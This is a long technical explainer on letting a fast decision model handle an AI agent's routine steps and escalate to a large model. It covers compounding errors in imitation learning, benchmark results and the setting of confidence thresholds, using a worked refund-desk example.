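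Long inputs also seem to cause errors. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tests, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% at about 20,000. This appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that Jev could look up a single entry perfectly at that length. Part of the drop may come from the mix of tasks. Within LongBench, Jev always found the paragraph that matched a description but got only 61.5% right on a Chinese text-classification task. If the harder tasks also have longer inputs, accuracy would fall with length even if length itself caused no errors.

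Length itself can still matter. Duan and colleagues tracked where the deciding sentence appeared in a long text. Jev did worst when that sentence was near the middle, scoring 80.4%, and two large models showed the same pattern. An agent's history fills up with similar-looking results, so a decision late in a task can be harder than the same decision near the start.

### How far a published error rate applies

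Li compared Jev with Laya, an open decision model, at 11 points where an agent's program might need a quick decision, giving both models identical inputs from 7,283 publicly sourced cases. Jev was more accurate at nine of the points. The models tied at the other two, where neither did well. In deciding whether a cheap model could handle a request, Jev chose the cheap model 99.5% of the time, so it was right on half of a balanced set. In judging whether a retrieved passage was relevant, both models scored about 61%. Jev also flagged personal data in 66% of the texts that contained none.

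Results for one decision model may not hold for another. When Li reversed only the order of the options, Jev changed 1.8% of its answers and Laya changed 30.3%. When choosing between a cheap and a strong model, Laya picked "cheap" for 58.5% of requests in one order and 82.3% in the other. Laya also has a fixed amount of space for all the options combined, so with 50 options it reads only about four tokens of each. Rewording the question and drawing new cases moved accuracy by 5 to 15 points for both models, so a developer needs to test the exact question the agent will use.

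Li then audited the study and found that some of its conclusions were wrong. In one experiment, Jev screened requests for a large model that reviewed their safety. Jev released the requests that looked harmless, and the large model read the remaining 65.6%. The first version of the study reported a saving of 23.9% but left out the cost of Jev's calls. Including them reduced the saving to 4.3%, and with a more cautious threshold the screen cost more than it saved. The reviewing model was so cheap that one call to Jev cost a fifth as much as a review. At the refund desk, a call to Jev costs less than 2% as much as a call to GPT-6 Sol, so leaving out Jev's calls would hardly change the estimate.

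Mistakes in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An early version of Li's test of whether to call a tool left out the user's request, and Jev scored 31% instead of 78.7%. Official answers can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues set aside 93 questions on which Qwen usually disagreed with the official answer even after reasoning. Jev disagreed with the official answer on 76 of these, and on 68 of those it gave Qwen's most common answer.

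### Which steps to treat as routine

A step's frequency is a poor guide to whether a fast policy can take it safely. Every refund request requires finding the order and deciding whether to pay, so the two steps are equally common. Jev almost always makes choices like finding the order correctly, but the decision to pay can depend on authority, missing information and a rule with several parts. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) offers a way to separate such steps by sorting an agent's decisions into ten types according to their purpose. Choosing a tool, judging whether the agent knows enough to proceed, and checking a finished result are separate types. A developer could measure the fast policy's errors for each type and estimate how much harm each kind of error does.

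An average error rate over all steps can hide the difference. Suppose 1,000 of the 14,000 steps that the refund desk's fast policy executes each day were decisions to pay or decline. If the policy got 4.3% of those wrong and 0.1% of the other 13,000, it would still make 56 errors a day, as in the earlier example, but 43 of them would be payment decisions. Sending all the payment decisions to GPT-6 Sol would cost about $12 a day more and lower coverage from 70% to 65%. The fast policy would then make 13 errors a day, none of them about whether to pay. Sol would also get some payment decisions wrong, but it could work through the return rule and the customer's history before deciding.

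## How do single errors affect a whole task?

At the refund desk, the fast policy takes 14 of the 20 steps in an average refund and gets 0.4% of them wrong. If an error at one step had no effect on the others, the probability that a refund contained no wrong action would be 0.996^14 = 0.945, so about 5.5% of refunds, or 55 a day, would contain at least one. If the large model took the same 14 steps with its error rate of 0.3%, the share would be 4.1%. Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error. With 50 delegated steps and an error rate of 0.4%, 18% of tasks would contain at least one.

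This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but real errors can cluster. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a comparison of seventeen fast systems and a reasoning model, reports that wrong actions were concentrated in situations where systems of every kind failed. If the desk's 56 daily errors occurred in groups of four per refund, they would affect only 14 refunds. Escalating those refunds to the large model might not help much, though, because it could find them hard too.

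An error can also cause further errors. Suppose a customer has two recent orders and the fast policy opens the wrong one. The agent then looks up the wrong delivery date, applies the wrong product's return rule and refunds the wrong amount, even though each of these steps may be right for the order it has open. If the fast policy was trained on the large model's past refunds, few of those examples included opening the wrong order, so the policy had little chance to learn to go back and open the right one.

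### How errors compound

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imperfect copying can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the share of situations in the expert's own runs where the learner would choose a different action. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

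extra cost of using the learner ≤ T²ε.

Until its first deviation, the learner only meets situations that the expert also reaches, so ε describes its error rate well. After that, the recordings no longer show how it will behave, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. If the first deviation is equally likely at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. If all the deviations happen at the first step, that number can reach T²ε.

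For the refund desk, take the large model as the expert, assume that it is always right, and count only the 14 delegated steps:

| Assumption | Formula | Wrong actions per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| An error has no effect on later steps | Tε | 56 |
| Every step after an error is wrong, and errors start evenly across the task | εT(T + 1)/2 | 420 |
| Every step after an error is wrong, and all errors start at the first step | T²ε | 784 |

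The number of affected refunds is about the same in all three rows. The first wrong action in a refund always happens in a situation that the large model's runs also reach, so at most 14 × 0.4% = 5.6% of refunds can go wrong. Compounding increases the number of wrong actions in each of those refunds from about one to as many as 14.

All of this assumes that the company measured the 0.4% on the large model's old refunds. That test cannot show what the fast policy does after its own mistakes, because every situation in it resulted from the large model's choices. If the company measured the 0.4% on live refunds, the figure already includes any follow-on errors.

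In some problems, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own previous prediction. For 14 steps and an error rate of 0.4%, the paper's formula gives 0.41 mistakes per sequence, about seven times the 0.056 that independent errors would produce.

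### Training on the learner's own situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It asks the expert what to do in the situations that the learner reaches. At the refund desk, it would work like this:

1. The large model handles some refunds, and the program records each situation and the action the model chose.
2. The developer trains a fast policy on these records.
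3. The fast policy handles further refunds, preferably in a simulation, and the large model labels every situation it reaches with the action that the large model would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new labels to the old records and retrains the fast policy on all of them.
5. The developer repeats steps 3 and 4, then keeps the version that performs best in validation.

If the fast policy opens the wrong order in step 3, the large model's label might be "return to the list of orders". The next version of the policy therefore has an example of how to recover.

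Ross and colleagues showed that a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches *itself* has an extra cost of at most

uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the large model can put a mistake right at once, u is about 1 and the desk has 56 wrong actions per 1,000 refunds. If putting it right takes two more steps, u is about 3 and the figure is 168. If nothing can put it right and every later step is lost, u can be as high as 14, which brings back the 784.

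The most harm a single error can do, u, depends on the task, and training does not change it. DAgger can teach a fast policy to recover from an error only where recovery is possible. An agent that looks up the wrong order can then look up the right one, but if it pays the wrong account, its best option may be to ask the recipient to return the money.

DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a car-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports a more modest result from tests in a game and a simulated conveyor. A small, fast model trained to copy a slower decision-maker made worse decisions in the situations it reached itself, and training on those situations only partly corrected this.

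DAgger also requires a model that the developer can retrain, and it needs many labels from the large model, although later variants need fewer. It therefore suits a company with its own small model better than one that rents Jev.

### When the quadratic cost disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying from recordings can avoid quadratic growth, without any labels on the learner's own situations. Their result has four conditions:

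- The developer trains the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, instead of a separate set for each position in the task.
- The policy is capable of copying the expert exactly.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

Let R be the most that a whole task can gain or lose, n the number of recorded tasks, and |Π| the number of policies that the training can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is then at most

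8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Task length does not appear in this formula. If only the final result of each refund matters, R is 1, and a longer refund is no harder to learn. If every step is scored separately, R equals T, and the bound grows linearly with task length. Over 14 steps, linear and quadratic growth differ by a factor of 14.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They calculated how much damage a given error rate per step could do, while Foster and colleagues calculated how small the error becomes after training on n complete tasks. When one set of parameters serves every step, a longer recording contains more examples of the same policy, so the error rate per step falls as tasks get longer. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

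They also showed that, under these conditions, no method can in general do better than linear growth when each step is scored separately, even if the method can query the expert during training. DAgger still has an advantage if the policy has separate parameters for each step. If the expert sometimes varies its choice, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

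A fast policy trained on the desk's logs would normally meet the conditions about the loss and the shared parameters. The other two are doubtful, because Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that a model answering in one pass cannot always match one that reasons in writing, and because language models often vary their answers. The theorem doesn't cover a rented model, which has never trained on the desk's recordings, so experiments are a better guide there.

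### Replacing the model that chooses the action

Duan and colleagues tested Jev on τ-bench, in which an agent uses a company's tools to help simulated retail and airline customers. In the original agent, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose each tool and filled in details such as the order number. In the modified agent, Jev chose every tool and decided when to reply, with no escalation, while DeepSeek still filled in the details and wrote the replies.

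| Tasks | Agent | Solved | Median time | One run in twenty took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | DeepSeek alone | 86.1% | 257 s | 662 s |
| Retail | With Jev | 73.9% | 147 s | 702 s |
| Airline | DeepSeek alone | 58.0% | 278 s | 795 s |
| Airline | With Jev | 48.0% | 243 s | 1,148 s |
| All | DeepSeek alone | 77.6% | 267 s | 696 s |
| All | With Jev | 66.1% | 161 s | 816 s |

The typical task took 40% less time, but the agent solved fewer tasks and its slowest runs became slower. Most of the long runs were failures. Sometimes Jev chose an unsuitable tool, and sometimes DeepSeek filled in the wrong details. Either mistake could lead to repeated lookups and retries until the agent ran out of time. A company that looked only at the median time would miss much of the harm from these runs.

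Duan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to errors that accumulate over an episode. Their figures don't show whether one error made the next more likely. The two agents averaged about 13.4 turns per task, so an extra 1.2% chance per turn of an independent, fatal mistake would alone lower the success rate from 77.6% to 66.1%. Each agent attempted each task only once, which leaves the size of the drop uncertain.

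### Games in which Jev chose every action

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give more direct evidence that one error makes later errors more likely. They had Jev choose every action in five text-based games and compared each choice with a reference action for the situation Jev had actually reached. The comparison shows whether Jev's decisions get worse as it moves away from the expert's path.

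In BabyAI-Text, a player follows instructions such as "go to the grey ball" on a grid. Jev chose the reference action 52% of the time on the first step, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on, below the 17% expected from random choice. Part of this drop occurs because the later figure excludes missions Jev finished early, leaving the harder ones. But Jev also got stuck in loops. After the first step, 96% of its forward moves ran into an object or a wall and changed nothing, and it then usually tried to go forward again. It completed 21% of the missions.

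The game's input contained only the last three observations, which might explain some of the repetition. In the simulated household ALFWorld, the input included the full history, yet 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps and had the same result. In 21 of the 134 games, it took the same useless action at least ten times in a row. Jev completed 35% of the games, compared with 90% for a hand-written expert program. Liu and colleagues measured 43% on another selection of household tasks, where the main difficulty was doing things in the right order.

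Jev also made mistakes it could not undo. In TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, it completed 42% of the games. In nine of the 15 cooking games it failed, it had prepared an ingredient differently from the recipe. In four treasure hunts, it picked up the wrong object, which ended the game.

Jev did much better at blackjack. It made the best possible choice in 90% of its decisions and won 42.6% of its hands, against 44.0% for perfect play. A hand takes only about 1.5 decisions, and the visible cards show everything the player needs to know, so an error has little chance to affect later decisions.

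The slippery grid of FrozenLake was hard for a different reason. Jev headed straight for the goal and slid into holes, so it reached the goal in 13% of games, compared with 75% for the best policy. Most of the problem disappeared when each option listed the squares where the move could end, because Jev could choose between outcomes but could not work them out from the rules.

The open model Qwen3.8-27B, answering in one pass without reasoning, completed 55% of the household games. In BabyAI-Text it got just as stuck as Jev, and 87% of its steps left the observation unchanged. So Jev is not the only model that loops. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the surrounding program should keep track of visited places and actions that had no effect.

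Some differences between agents come from the list of options rather than the model that chooses from it. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *When Faster Decisions Do Not Make Better Agents*. According to *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), they compared three household agents: the original, a language model that chose from a list of actions, and Jev with the same list. On Android phones, they compared only the original agents with the Jev versions. In one of the workflows, the Jev agent took one action per step while the original could take several, so its results partly reflect that design. Across the workflows, savings on individual decisions did not consistently lead to better results on whole tasks.

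### Delegation that improved the agent

*When Jev Helps and Hurts* tested handing selected decisions from six language models to Jev and leaving the rest with the original model. This raised the ALFWorld success rate of GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the six, from 79.9% to 97.0%. Jev decided where to search and what to do with an object once the agent was holding it.

In one task, mini had to clean a knife and put it on a countertop. On its own, it picked up the knife, tried to clean it without going to the sink, put it down, and repeated this until it reached the 50-step limit. With Jev's help, the agent carried the knife to the sink, cleaned it and brought it back, finishing in seven steps. Across all 134 tasks, the average number of actions that changed nothing fell from 2.04 to 0.03 per task.

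The other five models were strong enough to solve 97% to 100% of the tasks without delegating, and they stayed in that range with both decisions delegated. All six models used fewer of their own tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, went from 64,800 to 46,700 tokens per task and solved one task fewer.

Part of mini's improvement would have been possible without Jev. Mini solved 96 tasks when it saw only the last two steps and 107 when it saw the full history. Delegating the two decisions to Jev raised the total to 130, but that version also moved some of the task's instructions from mini to Jev, so the last 23 tasks reflect both changes. In a test on office documents, nearly all of the gain came from having the program recalculate mini's answers with code, which raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 28. Adding a check of the answers raised it to 29, whether Jev or mini did the checking.

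### Why the gains did not add up

Delegating search alone let mini solve 120 household tasks. Adding the decision about held objects raised that to 130, but adding the decision whether to pick something up lowered it to 110. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, delegating search and the decision about held objects left the success rate at 100%, but it fell to 91% when Jev also decided how to recover from failed actions.

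One task required the agent to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When search was delegated, the agent found the clock, picked it up and finished in three steps. When the pickup decision was also delegated, the agent went to the same desk, but Jev chose to leave the clock in all 14 pickup decisions, and the agent ran out of steps. In one of these decisions, Jev assigned a probability of 0.54 to taking nothing and 0.46 to taking the clock. With a threshold of 0.95, the program would have escalated that choice.

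How much each delegated decision helps depends on the others. Finding the clock is useless if the agent then doesn't pick it up, and knowing what to do with a held object helps little if the agent rarely finds the right one. A company therefore has to test the combination of decisions it plans to delegate, because it can't test each one separately and add up the gains.

A check on finished work can also reduce success. In a test with 280 spreadsheet tasks, Jev judged whether each result was acceptable, and the program sent rejected work back to the original model with some feedback. The experiment also included a version in which the original model did the checking:

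| Original model | Solved with no added check | Original model checks | Jev checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.6% |

Jev's check helped mini but lowered the success of the other five. The two smallest drops are only seven tasks each and could be due to chance. Checks by the original models lowered the same five scores, so some of the harm comes from the cycle of rejection and revision, whichever model judges.

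The same check can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a check leads a model to repair 30% of its wrong results and spoil 10% of its right ones. A model that is right 60% of the time gains 12 points from repairs and loses 6 from spoiled results, so it ends up 6 points better. A model that is right 88% of the time gains 3.6 points and loses 8.8, so it ends up 5.2 points worse, because it has few wrong results to repair and many right ones to spoil.

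Both effects occurred in the test. Mini once left a formula in a cell that needed a finished value, and Jev kept rejecting the result until the value was there. In another task, Sol left some cells blank, as the instructions required. Jev rejected the result, the feedback mentioned the empty cells, and Sol filled them with the word "Keep". Jev accepted the new version even though it was wrong.

### Which errors an agent can absorb

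Jev did badly when it chose every household action, but it helped mini reach 97% in the same environment. When it helped mini, Jev answered narrower questions, had instructions written for them, and left actions such as picking up the object to mini. The experiment did not test which of these differences mattered most. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* supports using narrow questions. Most of the wrong actions it examined came from models that had read the situation correctly, and when the decisive facts were known, code that combined the models' own answers could correct the decision.

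Whether Jev helps also depends on how good the decisions it replaces were. Mini was bad at carrying a task from one stage to the next, so Jev had many mistakes to prevent. On τ-bench, DeepSeek already chose tools well enough to solve 78% of the tasks, and replacing its choices introduced more errors than it removed. At the refund desk, the company should compare the fast policy with the large model on each delegated decision, because a general ranking of the two would not show where the replacement does harm.

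What happens after an error matters as much as how often errors occur. If Jev sends a household agent to an empty cupboard, the next observation shows that the cupboard is empty, and the agent has lost one or two of its 50 steps. In the BabyAI-Text loops, the next observation showed that nothing had changed, but Jev was the only model choosing actions, and it chose to go forward again.

The refund desk has some protection from such loops because the large model still takes six of the twenty steps. If those six fell at random, the fast policy would take an average of about 1.6 more steps after an error before the large model's next turn or the end of the refund. Even if all of those extra steps went wrong, the desk would have at most about 147 wrong actions a day, compared with 420 in the even-spread case above. This limit holds only if the large model detects the mistake and can reverse it,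 and it may not be able to reverse a payment.

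## Can the fast policy's confidence tell it when to ask?

The fast policy's confidence is a useful guide to when it should ask the large model. In several tests, most of Jev's mistakes were among its less confident decisions, so a program that escalated those decisions could match the large model's accuracy while calling it less often. But the confidence is not always a good estimate of how likely an action is to be wrong, which matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences.

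The developer has to choose the confidence threshold below which the fast policy passes a step to the large model.

### The threshold that the costs imply

Let c be the confidence, M the cost of a mistake and E the cost of an escalation. Suppose for now that c is the true probability that the action is right, and that the large model is always right. Acting then costs (1 − c) × M on average, and escalating costs E. The program should act if

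(1 − c) × M < E, which is the same as c > 1 − E/M.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) credits this way of setting a threshold to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can decline to classify a case, and to Charles Elkan's 2001 work on decisions where some errors are worse than others.

At the refund desk, a call to GPT-6 Sol costs about 1.2 cents under the earlier assumptions. If the customer's extra wait costs another 0.8 cents, each escalation costs 2 cents. If a wrong tag takes 10 cents of somebody's time to correct, the fast policy should tag without asking only when its confidence is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 1 − 0.02/50, or 99.96%. A single threshold for the whole agent would be too strict for tags or too lax for payments, so the developer should set one for each kind of action.

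M also has to include the harm that an error causes later in the task. Opening the wrong order costs almost nothing in itself, but if one in 20 of these errors leads to a wrong $50 refund, each error costs $2.50 on average, and the threshold for opening an order should be 99.2%.

The rule changes if the large model can be wrong too. If r is the probability that it would get this step wrong, escalating costs E + r × M, and the program should act if

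c > 1 − r − E/M.

| Cost of a mistake | Large model never errs | Errs on 0.3% of such steps | Errs on 5% of such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 80% | 79.7% | 75% |
| $1 | 98% | 97.7% | 93% |
| $50 | 99.96% | 99.66% | 94.96% |

The large model's average error rate is usually the wrong value for r, because steps that are hard for the fast policy tend to be hard for the large model too. Li and colleagues had Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, judge 4,850 answers or pairs of answers. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so escalating those cases would not have improved accuracy. On the rest, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%.

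The low threshold in the table's last column doesn't mean the payment is safe. At 96% confidence, paying costs an expected $2.00 in mistakes, and escalating to a large model that errs 5% of the time costs $2.52. If a person charges $1 per case and errs 0.5% of the time, escalating to them costs $1.25, the least of the three options.

### Ranking and calibration

The cost rule requires the fast policy's confidence to be calibrated, so that actions with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Other ways of setting a threshold require only good ranking, meaning that wrong actions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

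A policy's confidence can be well calibrated but fail to separate wrong actions from right ones, or the reverse. If a policy gives every action a confidence of 0.996 and is right 99.6% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right actions. Another policy might give 0.60 to every right action and 0.55 to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 would catch every error.

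Ranking is enough if the developer tries several thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the best one, or if the program always escalates a fixed share of steps, such as the least confident 30%. Calculating a threshold from costs requires calibration, at least near that threshold.

A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They sort decisions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of decisions in its band.

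Deußer and colleagues asked Jev whether each of 116 texts contained a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions into a model's input. Jev's probabilities separated attacks from harmless texts well, with an AUROC of 0.982. But with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "yes", Jev caught only half of the attacks, with no false alarms. The researchers found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated for choice questions, but that its yes/no answers needed thresholds tuned on examples.

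A developer can try to repair poor calibration with temperature scaling, which raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The policy becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1. Li and colleagues fitted T separately for three kinds of judgement and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. On new cases, the adjustment improved the probabilities for one kind and worsened them for the other two, so a developer needs to test it on examples from the same task that were not used to fit T.

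The threshold also has to match the number the program compares with it. Jev returns a confidence score as well as the probabilities. Deußer and colleagues give its formula as (K × p − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. With three options, a highest probability of 0.90 becomes a score of 0.85. The probabilities also depend on the type of question. When Li and colleagues put the same 48 decisions to Jev as choice questions and as yes/no questions, the probabilities differed by 5.5 percentage points on average.

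### How well calibrated is Jev?

On ordinary questions, Jev's calibration compares well with that of large models. Duan and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.053 on 10,938 questions, so Jev's confidence was typically about five points off. Every text-writing model in their test did worse, including GPT-6 Luna at 0.116, although Luna chose the right answer slightly more often. *System1-Arena* (2026) also found that decision models gave better-calibrated probabilities than fast closed language models. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B was more accurate than Jev in that test but less well calibrated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reported a calibration error of 0.019 for a newer version, Jev 1.14, when it chose the better of two answers.

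These averages are little guide to the very high confidences that expensive actions require. In Li and colleagues' tests, there were 2,332 cases where Jev gave its answer a probability of 1, and it was right in 97.8% of them. A company that needs 99.96% certainty before a $50 payment therefore could not get it by setting Jev's confidence threshold to 1. Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the test sets. Jev and GPT-6 were also both right or both wrong in all but two of these cases, so escalating them would have made almost no difference.

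Duan and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy when they asked about chance events. Their first 100 questions stated how common each of four labels was, which determined the true probabilities. Jev always picked the most common label, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true average was 36%. Qwen3.8-27B, answering without reasoning, was off by less than three percentage points on average. In another 100 questions, which also required taking a clue into account, Jev picked the most likely label only 67 times.

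The good calibration on ordinary questions is compatible with the poor result here. Jev always identified the most common label correctly, so 89% was not too high as a probability that it had chosen the best option, but it was far too high as a probability that the event would happen. An agent sometimes needs to know how likely the event is. Suppose records show that 36% of parcels with a certain tracking status are lost, and no other explanation is as common. A fast policy might pick "lost" with a confidence of 0.89, and a program with a threshold of 0.85 would pay the refund, although the parcel will probably turn up. Where such records exist, the program can calculate the probability itself.

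### REFLEX: a gate inside an agent

Wu and Lim tested a gate in REFLEX, an agent that executes Jev's more confident choices and escalates the others to a large model, Qwen3.8-Max. The 100 test tasks used simulated tools and ranged from single actions to ambiguous requests governed by a policy.

| Threshold | Tasks solved | Large-model calls per task | Coverage | Errors among executed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
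| Large model alone | 88% | 4.10 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.12 | 69.1% | 0.40% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 1.30 | 62.9% | 0.45% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 1.93 | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 2.18 | 46.8% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 2.30 | 43.9% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent solved seven more tasks than the large model alone and made 72.7% fewer calls to it. Jev executed 251 decisions without escalation. All but one were valid, and the agent recovered from the invalid one. With so few decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. All 65 tasks that Jev handled without any escalation succeeded.

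Raising the threshold above 0.5 did not help. At 0.5 the gate let through only one invalid decision, and each extra escalation replaced a choice that was probably right with one from a large model that sometimes failed. In later runs with three different large models, the agent failed on 21 tasks in total. None of these failures involved a wrong decision that Jev had executed, and all of them occurred in tasks with at least one escalation.

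The seven-task gain is less certain than the reduction in calls. When Wu and Lim ran the large model alone again on the same tasks, it solved 91 instead of 88, failing six it had solved before and solving nine it had failed. REFLEX again solved 95, so its lead fell to four tasks, which could be chance. The number of calls fell by 66% to 72% with all three large models.

Jev's confidence ranked its decisions well in this test, although its calibration was only moderate. Wu and Lim averaged the error rate of executed decisions over all levels of coverage and got 1.9% when the gate escalated the least confident decisions first, compared with 14.5% for random escalation. The expected calibration error was 0.129. Some confidences seem to have been too low, since Jev was almost never wrong on decisions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, where a calibrated policy would often be wrong.

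The gate escalated some kinds of decision much more than others. Jev replaced the large model in 99% of decisions about which tool to use, 77% of those about whether the task was finished, 56% of those about whether to look something up, and 28% of those about whether to ask for clarification. These differences fit Jev's error rates on the same kinds of decision in the earlier experiments.

### A language model that escalated itself

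Wu and Lim also ran 60 tasks from τ²-bench, a test in which simulated customers can act on the same records as the agent. Because Jev cannot generate text, a cheap language model filled in the details and wrote the replies.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 90.0% | 21.1 cents |
| Cheap language model alone | 76.7% | 1.9 cents |
| Cheap language model that chooses when to escalate | 91.7% | 4.1 cents |
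| REFLEX, threshold 0.5 | 85.0% | 5.7 cents |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.8 | 81.7% | 12.7 cents |

REFLEX cost about a quarter as much as the large model alone and solved three fewer tasks. Sixty tasks are too few to tell whether it was really worse, and its true success rate could be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 5 points higher. The cheap model that decided for itself when to escalate cost less than REFLEX and solved four more tasks, though that difference could also be chance. The test therefore did not show that Jev's gate has any advantage over letting a cheap language model ask for help.

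One reason may be that there were no wrong tool choices for a gate to catch. Wu and Lim found no wrong tools or arguments in any of the 300 runs, including the 45 that failed. On the older τ-bench, success fell by 11.5 points when Duan and colleagues let Jev choose every tool without a gate. The tasks and models were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the gate helped.

### Where errors pass the gate

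A confidence threshold of 0.5 worked in REFLEX's simulation, but it would have accepted many of the wrong BFCL calls described earlier, whose confidence averaged 0.78. A threshold that works for one kind of decision can therefore be unsafe for another.

Li and colleagues found similar variation when Jev judged pairs of answers. They showed Jev each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities to get its confidence.

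| Pairs that Jev judged | AUROC | Error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons (RewardBench) | 0.88 | 1.8% |
| Difficult questions on knowledge, logic, maths and code (JudgeBench) | 0.73 | 5.7% |
| Pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborately written (RM-Bench) | 0.76 | 7.9% |

Elaborate but wrong answers were especially misleading. When Jev's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 7 of 136 pairs in which both answers had the same style. A long, well-written complaint at the refund desk might mislead a fast policy in the same way, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

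In another test, Jev judged whether general written answers contained made-up claims, without any reference text to check them against. It agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. The AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did about as badly and were even more confident, which suggests that the input lacked the information needed to judge the answers.

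Large models also make confident errors. When each model judged every pair once, 21% of Jev's errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench had a confidence of at least 0.9. The figures were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reversing the order of the answers changed 95 of Jev's 1,850 verdicts, and 92 of those had a confidence below 0.9.

The gate therefore worked well on most of these judgements. With a threshold of 0.9, chosen in advance, the program escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. The two models together were right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. They did better than GPT-6 alone because they often erred on different pairs. Escalation could not help when both made the same mistake, as they did on 15 of Jev's 75 errors in JudgeBench. The results cover only single judgements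 of finished text, so they don't show what happens when an accepted error changes an agent's next step.

### Setting the threshold from examples

A developer who doesn't trust the calibration can choose the threshold on labelled examples. Li and colleagues' method starts by running both models on about 100 cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, the developer scores every case as +1 if the gated combination is right and the large model alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. If d is the average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of cases, the threshold is acceptable when

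d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02.

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the difference in accuracy, so a threshold is acceptable only if accuracy falls by at most two points even after allowing for the small sample. The developer then picks the lowest acceptable threshold, because it saves the most calls. If no threshold is acceptable, the program escalates every case.

Allowing for sampling error makes the chosen threshold much more reliable. Li and colleagues simulated the choice many times. When they required only that d itself be at least −0.02, the threshold lost more than two points on other cases in 40% to 50% of trials. This fell to about 5% of trials with the pessimistic estimate, and to 0.6% with a separate threshold for each of the two kinds of task.

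They then tried the method on two new kinds of task where Jev was weak, and it chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combination escalated 74% of the new cases to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy of 90.2%, while Jev alone reached 76.1%. This cost only a quarter less than using GPT-6 alone, because the gate could leave Jev only the decisions it was likely to get right.

### A limit on the share of wrong actions

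Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The developer first sets a limit α on the share of all steps that the fast policy may execute wrongly. With n labelled steps, let k be the number that the policy would have executed wrongly at a given threshold. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

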